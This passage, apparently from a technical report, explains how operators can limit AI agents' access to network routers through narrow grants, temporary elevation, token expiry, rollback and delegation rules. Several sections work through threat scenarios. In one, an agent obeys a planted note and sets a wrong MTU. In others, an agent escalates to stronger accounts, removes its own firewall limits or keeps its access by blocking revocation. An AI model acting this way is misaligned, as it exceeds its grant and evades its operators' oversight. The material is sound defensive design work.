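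Rule 2 also works only if the configuration already contains an MTU for this interface. If router A's 1,500 is a factory default, setting the MTU to 9,000 creates a new node, and undoing the change deletes it. NACM treats create, update and delete as separate rights, so a grant limited to "update" would wrongly deny the change at 02:00.

NACM's rules cannot restrict the value that a request writes. If the agent sets the MTU to 1,400, the request has the same username, operation and path as the correct request, so rule 2 permits it. NACM also does not require the user to have rights over nodes that change as a side effect of a permitted edit. In some data models, for example, choosing one option removes another option's settings. An administrator therefore has to study the data model as well as the path before granting write access to a node.

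The final denial also matters because a router may offer several data models that set the same underlying value, such as a standard path and a vendor's path for one MTU. A rule that forbids only the standard path leaves the vendor's path open. A list that permits one path and denies the rest blocks such alternatives.

### Checking typed commands with TACACS+

NACM covers NETCONF and RESTCONF, but many automation scripts instead log in to a router's command line, where TACACS+ can check the commands. The IETF specification for TACACS+ describes two methods. With session-based authorization, the central server typically assigns the user a privilege level from 0 to 15 at login. Each level includes everything the lower levels allow, so an agent that needs one command from level 15 receives every command at that level and below. With command-based authorization, the router checks with the server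 before running each command. Only this method can limit an agent to the specific commands it needs.

Each query contains the account name, the command and its arguments in order. On a router with Cisco-style commands, changing the MTU takes two lines, "interface GigabitEthernet0/7" and "ip mtu 9000". For the second line, the query would contain "ip" as the command, and "mtu" and "9000" as its arguments. The server could permit only these two lines, "ip mtu 1500" to undo the change, and the few lines that open and close configuration mode.

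Because the number is part of the command text, the rule can limit the value, which NACM can't do. However, "ip mtu 9000" doesn't name an interface, so the change is limited to the permitted interface only because the server refused every other "interface" command earlier in the session.

Matching the text of commands is fragile because different commands can have the same effect. An agent might change an MTU by loading a settings file or by using a command that configures several interfaces at once. Administrators should list the permitted commands rather than the forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden commands has to cover every such method.

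The text that the router sends may also differ from what the administrator expected. The IETF specification makes administrators and implementers responsible for ensuring that both ends interpret the arguments the same way. Oracle's *TACACS+ Authorization Command & Arguments Boundary* describes a product that put everything the user typed into the command field and sent no real arguments. Oracle later added an option to separate them. Under the original behaviour, a rule that permits the command "ip" with the argument "mtu" would never match, and the repair would stall. A rule that forbids the exact command "delete" could also fail to match "delete" followed by a filename. An operator can catch both errors by testing each rule on every type of equipment in use.

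*Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) over TLS 1.3* (Dahm, Heasley and colleagues, 2025) describes how to secure the connection between the router and the server. The older protocol only disguises its messages, so an attacker on the path can alter them undetected. For example, the attacker could make a remote command appear to come from a router's physical console, where some operators allow everything. In the December 2025 version, the router and server authenticate each other and encrypt all traffic. It uses port 300 by default instead of 49 to keep the two versions separate. The core protocol is otherwise unchanged, so the text rules are no more precise than before.

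### The account that logs in to the router

NACM and TACACS+ both base their decisions on a username. Neither has a standard field for an agent's token, and most routers can't read one, so an upstream component must check the token and then log in to the router with its own account. If that account has broader permissions than the token grants, the agent can gain access it was never given.

*Applicability of MCP for the Network Management* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement for older equipment. Operators already have Python scripts that log in to routers and run commands. A standalone tool server offers these scripts to agents as tools and runs them on request, so the routers need no changes. The scripts still need a login, and the easiest choice is their existing account, which often works on every router.

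With that account, only the tool server enforces the limits on the agent. A bug in its checks, a stolen password or a second tool that skips the checks would expose all 20,000 interfaces. The routers' logs also become much less useful. A TACACS+ record could show that the account "netauto" changed an MTU at 02:14, but an agent, a nightly script or an engineer testing the script could have made the change.

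An operator can narrow the account in stages:

| Account on the routers | MTU settings it can change | Excess factor | Who the router's log identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared account for the tool server | 20,000 | 10,000 | The tool server |
| A separate account for each agent, limited to MTU changes | 20,000 | 10,000 | The agent |
| The agent's account, enabled only on routers A and B | 100 | 50 | The agent |
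| An account for the task, with rules for two interfaces | 2 | 1 | The agent and the task |

Giving each agent its own account leaves the excess factor for MTU changes at 10,000, but it prevents the agent from shutting down interfaces or editing traffic filters, and it records the agent's name in the log. Enabling the account only on the two routers cuts the factor to 50, because each router has 50 interfaces. An operator could do this by enabling and disabling accounts, without writing a rule for each interface.

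Rules for a single task give the tightest limit, but each router stores its own NACM rules, so some component has to add them before the work and remove them afterwards. That component can change who has access to what, which makes it more dangerous than any agent. It should be separate from the tool server, and agents should have no way to call it. Task-specific rules are easier to manage with TACACS+ because the command rules are on a central server, where an operator can add a temporary rule for one account without editing any router.

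Some equipment supports only one broad account. In that case, the operator can keep the password in a separate service that opens the router session for the tool server, so neither the tool server nor the agent holds it. Routers can also refuse management logins from any address except that service's. If the service itself checks each request against the grant, an attacker who takes over the tool server gains much less.

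Better records also help investigators find out who made a change. The ICON draft (Wu et al.) requires software to track which agent or person made each change, and to lock the target beforehand with the owner's identity, the scope and an expiry time (CTL-10). If the tool server writes a task number in its own log and in the comment on the router's commit, an investigator can match the two. Matching them doesn't prevent unauthorized changes, and an attacker who controls the tool server could write a false task number.

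### Tool descriptions and limits across the network

A router's rules can't express a limit such as "two routers at most" because each router applies only its own rules. CTL-7 in ICON requires limits both across devices and on each device. A system must be able to restrict an agent to particular network domains, sets of devices, protocols and tools, and to particular YANG nodes, operations and datastores. A datastore is a separate copy of the configuration, such as the draft or the live version.

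NACM covers only part of this list. It can restrict nodes and operations, but its rules apply to every datastore, so it can't allow an agent to edit a node in the draft but not in the live version. The controller or the tool server has to enforce limits on domains, sets of devices and tools. CTL-7 doesn't cover the values an agent may write, so a system could meet the requirement and still accept an MTU of 1,400.

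To apply limits by tool, the controller needs reliable information about what each tool does. Yang and colleagues' MCP draft proposes that tool servers attach a description to every tool, which would cover the type of operation, its scope, the protocols used, the risk level and whether the tool supports rollback. The description could also state which authorization and human approval the tool requires, and how fresh its data is. For the tool that sets an MTU, it might read "write, single interface, medium risk, supports rollback, requires approval".

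A policy engine could use such a description to hide every write tool during diagnosis. But the description covers the tool as a whole, while the risk of a particular call also depends on the link involved. The draft presents the descriptions as an aid to choosing tools, so they limit nothing until other software acts on them. That software shouldn't rely on a risk level assigned by the tool's supplier until someone has reviewed it. Showing the labels to the model isn't enough, because it may still choose a more powerful tool than the task needs.

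Some proposed tools are so broad that no description can make them safe. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Extensions for Network Equipment Management* (Zeng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests running a tool server on the router, with the controller as its client. One tool, "network.cli.configure", enters configuration mode and sends commands. A grant that permits this tool without checking its arguments permits nearly any change to the router. Another tool, which edits YANG data, is better suited to narrow rules because its arguments can name a single node.

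The draft by Zeng and colleagues also has an error message that advises users who lack permission to "escalate role or use lower-privilege account". An engineer would read this as a prompt to request access through the usual process, but an agent may treat it as an instruction and try a more powerful account. A safer message would state what the router refused and where to request approval, without suggesting another account. Version 00 of the draft was due to expire in May 2026, so implementers still have time to change the wording.

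Network equipment can also restrict which systems an agent can reach. *Campus Agent Identification and Scope-Down Access Control* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for campus networks, which connect the buildings of a company or university. Agents there call many older services that can't check an agent's task, and upgrading them all would be impractical. In the proposal, a switch or gateway between the agent and the service identifies the agent and enforces the limits of its task. It can check the agent's token itself or obtain a token with a smaller scope for the service.

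An operator could use the same idea on its management network. A firewall could let the agent reach only the tool server, and let the tool server reach only routers A and B during the repair. This would stop the agent from using a forgotten login on a third router. It wouldn't limit what the agent does on A and B, because NETCONF traffic is encrypted, so the firewall can't distinguish an MTU change from a shutdown.

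Shang and colleagues warn that the approach fails if agent traffic can bypass the enforcing device, and they recommend isolating that traffic to prevent this. They also advise keeping the agent's identity separate from the user's in audit logs. In network operations, the enforcing device may be one that the agent configures. An agent that can edit traffic filters on the management firewall can remove its own limits, so no agent must be granted access to that firewall.

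### Narrow tools and reliability

Limiting an agent to narrow tools for safety need not make it less capable. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent did better with a narrow, well-designed tool than with a raw command line. The study gave one language model the same tasks through different interfaces, with the same prompt and maximum number of steps, on an emulated network of about 25 nodes shared by many customers.

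The raw shell let the agent type anything. A more limited command line accepted only configuration commands and let the agent restore a snapshot. A third version also blocked a list of destructive commands. With the typed service request, the agent made one structured call for a whole service. The software behind it configured all the routers, tested the result and undid the change if something failed.

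| Interface | Set up a new service | Make five changes to a live service | Set up a new service during faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Limited command line | 7 of 20 | Not tested | 2 of 4 |
| Limited command line with blocked commands | 11 of 20 | Not tested | 1 of 4 |
| Typed service request | Not tested | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

On the live service, the agent with the raw shell built about 85 percent of the required connections in every run but never finished within its 40-step limit. It used about 375,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes). With the typed request, it finished in 3 steps and used about 42,000 tokens. Each interface had only six runs, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the command-line versions are much less certain.

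Bracciale and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of narrower access, because the typed tool also came with tested procedures, automatic rollback and a control channel that the injected faults didn't affect. They didn't test NETCONF with YANG, the level where NACM applies. They also note that a typed tool can't express a configuration its designers didn't anticipate, so a command line may do better on unusual tasks.

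None of the 88 runs damaged another customer's service, even when the agent had the raw shell. Bracciale and colleagues credit the agents' habit of giving up when stuck and the network's design, which gave each customer a separate routing table. With only 88 runs, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 3 percent, while the researchers' target for live networks is about 1 in 100,000. Separate routing tables also wouldn't contain a wrong MTU on a backbone link, because every customer's traffic crosses the same interface.

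The result gives operators a good reason to build narrow tools, because an agent that finishes its task in three calls has less need to look for a more powerful tool. But the typed tool had to change several routers in one call, so the software behind it needed access to all of them. A narrow tool therefore makes it more important to limit the account it uses.

### When the permitted change is wrong

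Suppose the agent reads a planted note and sets the MTU on both interfaces to 1,400. The tool, the interfaces and the time all fall within the grant. NACM permits the edit, and the router's validation accepts the number because it is a legal MTU. To stop the edit, either the tool server or the controller must check the value.

The controller is better placed to validate the whole change because it can compare the value with the design database and confirm that both ends of the link will match. It can also reject a plan that would overload a neighbouring link while routing sessions reset. ICON's CTL-13 assigns part of this work to the agent, which must verify that its configuration matches the operator's intent. That may catch slips, but the agent's check will pass 1,400 if the agent has wrongly concluded that this value is correct, so the controller should run its own check.

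Validation can't catch an error in the design. If someone entered 1,400 in the database years ago and that value is wrong, the controller will approve it and may reject the right one. A test on the live link can reveal the problem, and rollback then limits how long it lasts.

Many routers support a confirmed commit, in which the router applies the new settings and starts a timer. If no confirmation arrives before the timer runs out, the router automatically restores the previous settings. This works even if the change cuts the connection to the controller or the agent crashes. In an example by Zeng and colleagues, the router advertises a timeout of 300 seconds.

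A 300-second timer is too short for the MTU task, whose end condition requires ten minutes without lost packets. The operator could set a longer timer, such as 15 minutes, or the controller could confirm the change after a quick test with 9,000-byte packets and use the grant's undo permission if losses return later. Either way, the controller has to coordinate the two routers, because the mismatch that caused the fault returns if A keeps the new value while B's timer runs out.

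Whoever sends the confirmation decides whether the change stays. An agent that had a plausible reason for making a wrong change may also find one for confirming it. A small program that sends the test packets and counts the losses would be less likely to confirm a wrong change, so it should send the confirmation, and the agent's credential should lack permission to do so. NACM can't enforce this restriction by itself because a confirmation uses the same commit operation as the original change, so the controller has to withhold the second commit.

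Wu and colleagues require rollback at three scales: a step or group of steps, a whole task, and every task that shares one context, such as a long troubleshooting conversation. Larger rollbacks need more care because they can undo unrelated work. Suppose an agent has changed two MTU values since 02:00, and an engineer made an unrelated repair at 02:30. Restoring the full configuration from 02:00 would also undo the repair. Writing back only the two earlier MTU values avoids this.

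A rollback restores the router's settings but cannot recover lost traffic. If an MTU change resets routing sessions, a failed repair interrupts them twice, once when the change takes effect and again when the router reverses it. For a link with no spare path, an operator may prefer to have an engineer check the value before the first commit, even if the rollback timer would undo a mistake within minutes.

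## Limiting how long an agent keeps its privileges

A rollback timer can reverse a wrong change, but the agent keeps the permission that let it make the change. Sun and colleagues treat the prolonged retention of highly privileged agents as a separate risk from excessive authorization. Even a narrow grant for the MTU task is unnecessary once the link is healthy. Until someone revokes it, anyone who steals the agent's credential can use every permission the agent still holds. The agent may also misuse the grant, for example after reading an instruction planted in a later ticket.

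A standing account works for all 8,760 hours of the year. If the agent makes twelve MTU repairs a year, each in a two-hour window, it needs write access for only 24 hours, so the account works for 365 times as long as the job requires. If the account covers 20,000 interfaces and each repair involves only two, it can also change 10,000 times as many interfaces as a repair needs. Together, these give the agent 175.2 million interface-hours of access a year, which is 3.65 million times the 48 it needs.

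Limiting access to short windows helps most against credential theft. If a thief tries a stolen credential at a random moment, the chance of hitting one of the twelve windows is 24 hours in 8,760, or about 0.3 percent. But a thief can also wait for a window, and attacks on the systems that manage a network may go undetected and continue for years, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026). Each window therefore needs a new credential that the holder of an old one can't obtain. Time limits don't protect against a planted log entry that the agent reads at 02:10, when its access is legitimate.

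Read access should end too. The Code applies least privilege to read-only administrators because they may easily become able to change how network equipment behaves, since the equipment commonly trusts its management interface. Its remedy is to have management tools copy the necessary data to a separate, secure store. An inspection agent could then read counters from the store all year without logging in to a router.

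### Temporary elevation, step by step

Elevation is a temporary increase in an agent's permissions, granted on request. For the MTU task, it could work like this:

1. At 23:00, an engineer opens a change ticket that names the link, the fault and the window from 02:00 to 04:00.
2. The agent diagnoses the fault with read access. At 01:30, it cites the ticket and requests permission to write the MTU on the link's two interfaces. Software rejects any request for a device or time outside the ticket.
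3. A second engineer logs in with a second factor, reads the plan and approves it.
4. At 02:00, a credential service issues a short-lived credential for this task, and a separate program adds the matching rules on routers A and B.
5. The agent makes the change, and a test program checks the link.
6. Access ends when the engineer closes the ticket or at 04:00, whichever comes first. The credential service stops renewing the credential, and the separate program removes the rules and closes the agent's sessions.
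7. The separate program tries the old credential on both routers and confirms that they refuse it.

Operators may skip the last step because a removal command usually reports success. The ICON draft requires systems to distinguish "command accepted" from "command applied" when a supervisor stops an agent. The result must be completed, partially completed, failed or unknown. The same distinction is useful when removing access. If router B is unreachable at 04:00, the result is "partially completed", and someone has to finish the removal later.

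A grant can also expire without stopping work that the agent has already handed over. If the controller has queued the write to router B when the grant ends, it will still carry out the write with its own account, which hasn't expired. Under the draft's cancellation rules (CTL-4), the system removes queued actions, stops running ones and reverses them where feasible, and treats a request to cancel a completed action as a request to undo it. The program that ends the grant therefore has to cancel the agent's queued actions as well.

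CTL-9 in the same draft describes a slower elevation, in which an agent moves from read-only access to restricted writing and then to autonomous execution as it proves reliable. An operator could implement this by giving a trusted agent permanent write access, but that would bring back the retention problem. A safer method is to raise the maximum privileges the agent may request while still ending each grant when its task ends.

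### How quickly revocation takes effect

A token is a piece of signed data that a program presents with each request to show what it may do. A tool server can often check the signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the service that issued the token. This is fast, but the tool server doesn't learn that someone has revoked the token, so it continues to accept it until it expires. A shorter lifetime reduces the delay but requires more tokens:

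| Token lifetime | Longest delay after revocation | Average delay | Tokens for a two-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 24 |
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 seconds | 120 |

The averages hold if revocation is equally likely at any point in a token's life. During the delay, the agent's other limits still apply. If the tool server allows one write a minute, a five-minute token permits about five more writes, all on the two interfaces in the grant.

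Short-lived tokens make the agent more dependent on the issuing service. If the agent renews each token halfway through its lifetime, it can work through an outage of up to half that lifetime, which is an hour for a two-hour token but only 2.5 minutes for a five-minute one. The tool server could instead check every request with the issuer, which makes revocation almost immediate but stops all work whenever the issuer is down. A reasonable compromise is to use longer-lived tokens for reading counters and five-minute tokens for writing.

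Expiry handles failures better than revocation, because an agent loses its access when a renewal fails but keeps it when a revocation message gets lost. Short-lived tokens also make it practical to restrict many agents at once. CTL-17 requires systems to be able to switch permissions from read-write to read-only when threats rise or the network's health declines. With five-minute write tokens, the issuer can do this within five minutes by refusing renewals, without contacting every tool server. Under the Code, operators are expected to document how tokens expire and how to revoke them for each programming interface.

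A login session on a router can last longer than the credential that opened it. When a session opens over SSH, the encrypted protocol that carries command-line logins and most NETCONF sessions, the router checks the credential and might not check it again. An agent that logs in at 03:59 with a credential valid until 04:00 could still be connected at noon.

What the agent can do in that session depends on how the router authorizes requests. NACM applies its rules to each request, so removing the rule that permits the MTU change should block further writes. If TACACS+ authorizes each command, the central server can start refusing the account's commands immediately. If TACACS+ authorizes only the session, the agent keeps its privilege level until the session closes. In every case, an operator should close the session and then check that the agent hasn't reconnected.

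Closing an agent's session too soon can undo a good repair. Under NETCONF, if the session that made a confirmed commit closes before anyone confirms the change, the router restores the old settings. A client can request an exception that lets another session confirm the change. Without that exception, a program that closes all the agent's sessions at 04:00 would make the router undo a correct MTU change that was still being tested. The controller should therefore confirm or reverse the change before closing the session.

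### Maintenance windows

ICON's requirement CTL-5 confines agents to authorized maintenance windows. It makes more sense to apply this rule only to changes, because otherwise an agent couldn't diagnose a fault outside those windows. For the MTU task, the agent could read counters from 23:00 but make changes only between 02:00 and 04:00.

The window must leave time to undo the change. If it closes at 04:00 and the router has a 15-minute rollback timer, the agent must commit by 03:45 for the router to reverse an unconfirmed change before the window closes. If write access ends after the agent changes the MTU on router A but before it changes router B, the two MTUs still won't match. The controller should refuse to start a repair after the latest safe time, even if the agent's credential is still valid.

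In central Europe, a window from 02:00 to 04:00 local time lasts one hour on the night the clocks go forward and three on the night they go back. Setting the window in universal time avoids this. The tool server, controller and routers must agree on the time, because a router with a slow clock may accept an expired credential. The ICON draft requires an authoritative clock source across all components, mainly to keep timestamps consistent across its records, but credential expiry depends on the same clock source.

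CTL-5 also requires agents to check that their information is fresh before they act. An engineer might approve the MTU plan at 01:30 because the link carries little traffic. If a fault elsewhere moves traffic onto the link at 02:20, resetting the link's routing sessions would do much more damage. The controller can compare the current load and MTU values with those in the approved plan and request a new approval if either has changed.

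Another requirement in the draft, CTL-16, has agents trigger automatic repairs when the network's actual state drifts from its intended state, unless operators have disabled this. If an MTU drifts at 14:00, CTL-16 requires a repair, but CTL-5 forbids one until the next window. The two requirements are compatible if the automatic step opens a ticket and requests a grant, but they conflict if the agent has standing write access to repair drift at any hour.

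### Approvers who stop reading

Temporary access creates more requests than standing access, so engineers are more likely to approve them without reading them carefully. If an operator's agents make 300 requests a day and each takes two minutes to read carefully, approval takes ten hours a day. An engineer with other work will usually check only that each request looks familiar. A request with a planted wrong MTU would pass that check, because it has a normal ticket, a normal tool and two valid interfaces.

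Operators can reduce the number of decisions by having people approve tasks instead of individual tokens. The MTU repair then needs only one approval for all 24 of its five-minute tokens, and software can renew them until 04:00. Software can also approve small, reversible changes that match a template engineers have reviewed. Engineers then have time for requests that differ from the template, such as a repair on a backbone link.

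CTL-8's escalation chains help when the first approver is asleep, but a request should go to the next approver only if the current one doesn't answer. If a refusal also sends it to the next person, the agent will eventually reach someone who approves it. A request that nobody answers before 04:00 should expire.

An operator can measure whether approvers read requests carefully by occasionally sending a test request that they should refuse, such as an MTU value that contradicts the design. The test system must block the change even if someone approves it. Twenty tests can be enough to reveal carelessness, since an approver who misses a quarter of wrong requests has only a 0.3 percent chance of catching all 20.

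Automation can also make written justifications meaningless. Under the Code, operators should update an open ticket daily with the reason access is still necessary. An agent can write a plausible reason every day, even after it no longer needs access. The daily entry can limit how long an agent keeps its privileges only if a named engineer writes it or at least confirms it.

### What the UK Code requires

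The revised Code (version 1.1) has been in force since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued it on 14 July 2026. Under the Communications Act 2003, a code comes into force on publication unless it specifies another time. The first version also came into force on publication, on 1 December 2022 (UK government, 2022).

The Code is guidance, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026 (accessible)* (2026) confirms that the revision didn't change the law. The Code applies to public telecoms providers with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million. A provider may meet its legal duties in another way, but Ofcom, the regulator, can require it to explain why. Courts must take the Code into account where it is relevant.

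Binding regulations from 2022 require providers to revoke credentials that are no longer needed. Providers must also take appropriate measures to ensure that each user or system with access to a security critical function has its own credential. A security critical function is one whose operation is likely to have a material impact on all or a material part of the network. Accounts that can change these functions need multi-factor authentication. One authorized person must propose any significant or manual change to a security critical function, and another must approve it.

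That last rule refers to people, so it is unclear whether an agent can count as the proposer. It is safer for one engineer to submit the agent's plan and another to approve it. The approval step is also a good point to require the second factor, which an agent can't meaningfully supply.

The Code sets a date by which it expects providers to adopt each measure. These bear most directly on agents:

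| Expected by | Measure |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | A unique account for each privileged user, and separate emergency credentials for each piece of equipment |
| 31 March 2027 | Temporary privileged access tied to a ticket, with automatic revocation when the ticket closes |
| 31 December 2028 | Trusted and validated data and software in automation, with checks on the outputs |
| 31 December 2029 | Service accounts that follow least privilege, each dedicated to one task or service, with frequent changes of credentials |

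The March 2027 measures closely match the steps for elevating privileges. Administrators must not be able to grant themselves privileged access, and each new account must start from a least-privilege template, not a copy of another user's permissions. The change log for the UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) shows that the 2022 version already expected every administrative access to be authorized, time-limited and linked to a purpose or ticket. The revision added that providers should monitor this access.

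A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so an agent will often use one. The Code describes these accounts as prime targets because they often have widespread, high privileges. Under the Code, providers should use few of them, keep their passwords out of scripts and logs, and audit them regularly to remove any that are unneeded. After consulting the industry, the UK government set December 2029 as the date for the two specific measures on service accounts, according to its *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026).

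The Code's wording gives operators good reason to apply the ticket rule to their agents from March 2027, rather than let them keep standing access until the later date. The glossary treats any access over the management plane, the part of a network that configures and monitors the rest, as privileged. The guidance on that plane covers automated management systems, and the chapter on unauthorized access includes connections between machines. However, the glossary defines a privileged user as a person. An agent that changes MTUs through a service account seems to fall under both sets of measures, so the earlier date is safer to plan for. A vendor-run agent should reach the network through a system that the operator controls, with a ticket for each access.

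The regulations require providers to automate changes to security-critical functions where possible, and the Code says automation reduces human error and speeds up security updates. Under the Code, providers should also decide which activities are suitable for automation, considering whether the input comes from a trusted source, whether the software runs with more privilege than it needs, and how easily staff can undo a change or return to manual work. Each automated process needs a named business owner and a named operational owner.

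Automation that can affect a material part of the network is itself likely to be a security critical function, and an agent that can write to 400 routers would probably qualify. The two-person rule could then apply to significant changes to the agent, such as a new model or new instructions, as well as to the changes it makes on routers.

This guidance covers automation in general. It connects to AI only by referring to the National Cyber Security Centre's machine learning principles, which it says apply equally to automation. It doesn't address software that chooses its own steps or treats a log entry as an instruction. Its advice to check that outputs are as expected works for the final MTU value but is harder to apply to a diagnosis that can take many paths. The UK government discusses AI in its response to the consultation, saying that it brings operational benefits to telecoms but also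 helps attackers find weaknesses in networks. Some respondents said that a single measure on automation was not enough to monitor compliance, but the government decided that adding more after the consultation would not be proportionate.

### When the authorization server is unreachable

A network fault can cut an agent off from the server that authorizes its repairs. The agent might then diagnose the fault but lack permission to fix it. An operator has to decide in advance what the agent may do, because nobody can send it new instructions during the outage.

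CTL-14 in the ICON draft requires agents to support at least one of three fallback modes. The table shows each mode's effect if the agent loses contact after changing the MTU on router A but before changing it on router B.

| Mode | What the agent does | Effect on the MTU repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-Safe | Aborts current and pending actions and becomes read-only | The two ends still differ, and if a rollback timer or an engineer restores A, the original mismatch returns |
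| Fail-Hold | Completes the current action and rejects new requests | The agent changes B if the "action" is the whole repair, but not if it is a single write |
| Fail-Local | Continues with authorizations stored locally | The agent changes B and can go on to other work it has permission for |

Fail-Safe suits changes that can reverse themselves, since a confirmed commit restores router A's old value automatically. Fail-Hold is better where stopping halfway is worse than finishing or not starting, provided the operator defines the complete repair as one action. Both prevent the agent from starting work on the outage itself.

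Fail-Local gives the agent the most freedom and is the most dangerous, because nobody can revoke the agent's permissions while it is out of contact. An attacker who has misdirected the agent could preserve the agent's access by blocking its connection to the authorization server. CTL-14 doesn't limit how long stored authorizations last, so the operator should keep each authorization's original expiry time. A grant for the MTU task would then still end at 04:00. Fail-Local is easier to justify for reading counters than for writing configurations.

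Token lifetimes can override the chosen mode. If the tool server accepts only five-minute tokens and the agent can't renew them, the agent loses access within five minutes in any mode. An operator who wants Fail-Local to work through a two-hour outage needs tokens that last at least two hours, which slows revocation even when there is no outage. The enforcement points should also apply the fallback rules themselves, because a misdirected agent may ignore them.

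Emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, let engineers log in when the normal system fails. The Code allows providers to suspend some security requirements temporarily in an emergency, but they must record the reason and duration, then check that the suspension hasn't compromised the network. Use of an emergency account must raise an alert, and staff must investigate the circumstances and audit the logs. The credentials should work only once, so the example network needs a separate credential for each of 400 routers, kept in a protected store that engineers can still reach during the outage.

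Agents shouldn't hold these emergency credentials. The Code allows only the people responsible to access them, and only in an emergency. Language models often turn to stronger tools after ordinary ones fail, so an agent with an emergency password might treat a brief timeout at the authorization server as an emergency. An agent without the password can still help by analysing logs and proposing commands for an engineer to check and enter.

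A separate management network reduces the need for emergency accounts because engineers and agents can reach routers even when customer traffic has stopped. It helps only if everything else needed for a repair is also independent of the failed network. This includes the credential service, the clock, the approval system and the language model, which an outside company may host. The Code requires the second authentication factor to be independent of the provider's network, so an engineer at a mobile operator doesn't have to wait for a login code on a phone that has lost service. It also advises against running a central orchestration tool on the equipment the tool manages, because a failure of that equipment could block recovery.

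The management network is itself an attractive target. The Code cites T-Mobile's 2021 data breach, which exposed the personal data of nearly 50 million customers. The cause may have been test equipment that left the core network's management plane open to the internet, which would have let the attacker reach operational servers and guess a password. An operator that builds a separate path for emergencies therefore has to restrict and monitor it at all times.

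An agent that reconnects after an outage could also bring the outage back. Suppose an engineer uses an emergency account to change a route and restore service, but has no time to update the design database. When the agent reconnects, it detects that the live network differs from the design and restores the design, as CTL-16 requires. Operators should disable automatic repairs during an emergency and re-enable them only after engineers have recorded the emergency changes.

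### Retiring an agent

Operators retire agents for several reasons. Sun and colleagues mention replacement by a better agent, changes to the service and long inactivity. Their draft requires more than switching the agent off. Operators must also remove its identity, permissions and tool connections, clear its memory, end its links with other agents and archive its records. A full sequence could run as follows:

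1. Stop new tasks, including scheduled ones, and let current changes finish or reverse them.
2. Close the agent's sessions on the tool server, the controller and the routers.
3. Revoke its tokens, certificates and passwords, and any authority it has delegated to other agents. Check the session list again, because software often reconnects automatically.
4. Delete its accounts, SSH keys and access rules from the controller and every device.
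5. Clear its memory and stored prompts, which may contain configurations, passwords or planted text. If an investigation needs this material, move a protected copy to the archive first.
6. Archive the logs with the agent's identity, and never give that identity to another agent. Otherwise, an old entry might appear to describe the new agent's actions.
7. Test that access fails on every path the agent used.

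Sun and colleagues require retirement to be verifiable, but their list doesn't include the final test. If the old credential produces a timeout, the router may be down, so the test should produce an explicit refusal while a working test account connects over the same path at the same time. It should cover direct NETCONF and SSH logins as well as the tool server, since the agent may have had a login that bypassed the controller.

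### Idle agents and routers that were offline

An idle agent is easy to miss because it causes no errors or alarms and doesn't appear in activity reports. The engineer who set it up may have changed jobs, but its credentials still work. An operator can find such agents by comparing the register of agents, the accounts that exist on systems and devices, and the log of each agent's activity. An account with no entry in the register is an orphan, and the operator should disable and investigate it. If a registered agent has done nothing for a long time, its owner should decide whether it keeps its access. Permissions that an active agent never uses belong in a permission review instead.

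The time limit for inactivity depends on how often the agent normally works. If twelve repairs a year arrive at random, the chance of none in a 30-day period is about 37 percent, so a 30-day limit would often flag a useful agent. The chance falls to about 5 percent for 90 days and 0.3 percent for 180. An agent that prepares an annual capacity plan would exceed all three limits. Suspension is a good first response to an agent exceeding its limit because the owner can reverse it, and an agent that receives a new grant for each task loses little while suspended.

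A retired agent's account can remain on routers that are offline when it is removed from the rest. Suppose the removal succeeds on 397 of 400 routers, while two are without power and one is a spare in a warehouse. Those three routers still have the agent's account and key, even though a report would show 99 percent success. When one returns to service, the old credential may work again. Restoring an old backup can also bring back a deleted account on a router that was online throughout.

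The operator therefore needs to treat each removal as incomplete until every device has confirmed it, and to check a returning router's accounts before connecting it to the management network. Certificates that expire after a few hours make this easier because they become invalid without any message to the router. But a router that has spent months without power may start with the wrong date and accept an expired certificate, so it has to set its clock before accepting logins.

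## Passing authority from people to agents and between agents

A delegation chain is the series of grants that passes authority from a person or system, through one or more agents, to an action. Chains become common when operators divide a repair between specialized agents, and they make it harder for a controller to identify whose authority a request uses. An agent is not fully retired if other agents can still use authority that it passed to them.

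### Acting for itself or for an engineer

An inspection agent that reads counters on all 400 routers every night acts with its own authority, because the operator gave it a standing job and engineers don't request the individual readings. An agent that corrects an MTU setting because an engineer assigned it the ticket acts with delegated authority. The difference determines whose permissions limit the action and who is accountable for it.

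*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how OAuth handles agents that act on their own authority and agents that act on authority delegated by a person. An agent with its own authority authenticates to an authorization server and receives a token in its own name. When an engineer delegates authority, the engineer logs in to the server and approves the access. The agent then receives a token that identifies the engineer as the subject and the agent as the client, without ever handling the engineer's password. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, because a planted instruction could get the model to disclose them.

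An easier method is to give the agent a copy of the engineer's own token. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) calls this impersonation and warns that an attacker who compromises the agent gains everything the token allows. If the engineer can configure the whole network, the agent receives write access to 20,000 interfaces for a task that needs two. It may also receive the engineer's right to approve changes, so it could approve its own plan under the engineer's name. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) points out that when an agent acts with a person's own credentials, no record can establish that the approver was anyone other than the agent.

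Red Hat's proposed remedy is permission intersection, which allows an action only if both the agent and the person have permission to take it. Reece explains why a system needs both checks. If it checks only the agent's permissions, someone could get the agent to change equipment that they have no right to touch. If the agent inherits the person's permissions, anyone who compromises the agent gains all of them.

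An engineer and an agent may both have broad access, so the intersection can still exceed what the task needs. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, therefore adds the task as a third limit:

ceiling = task template ∩ person's authority ∩ agent's authority

The system then applies the equipment owner's policies. An agent can request less access than this limit allows, but it needs a newly authorized task to get more.

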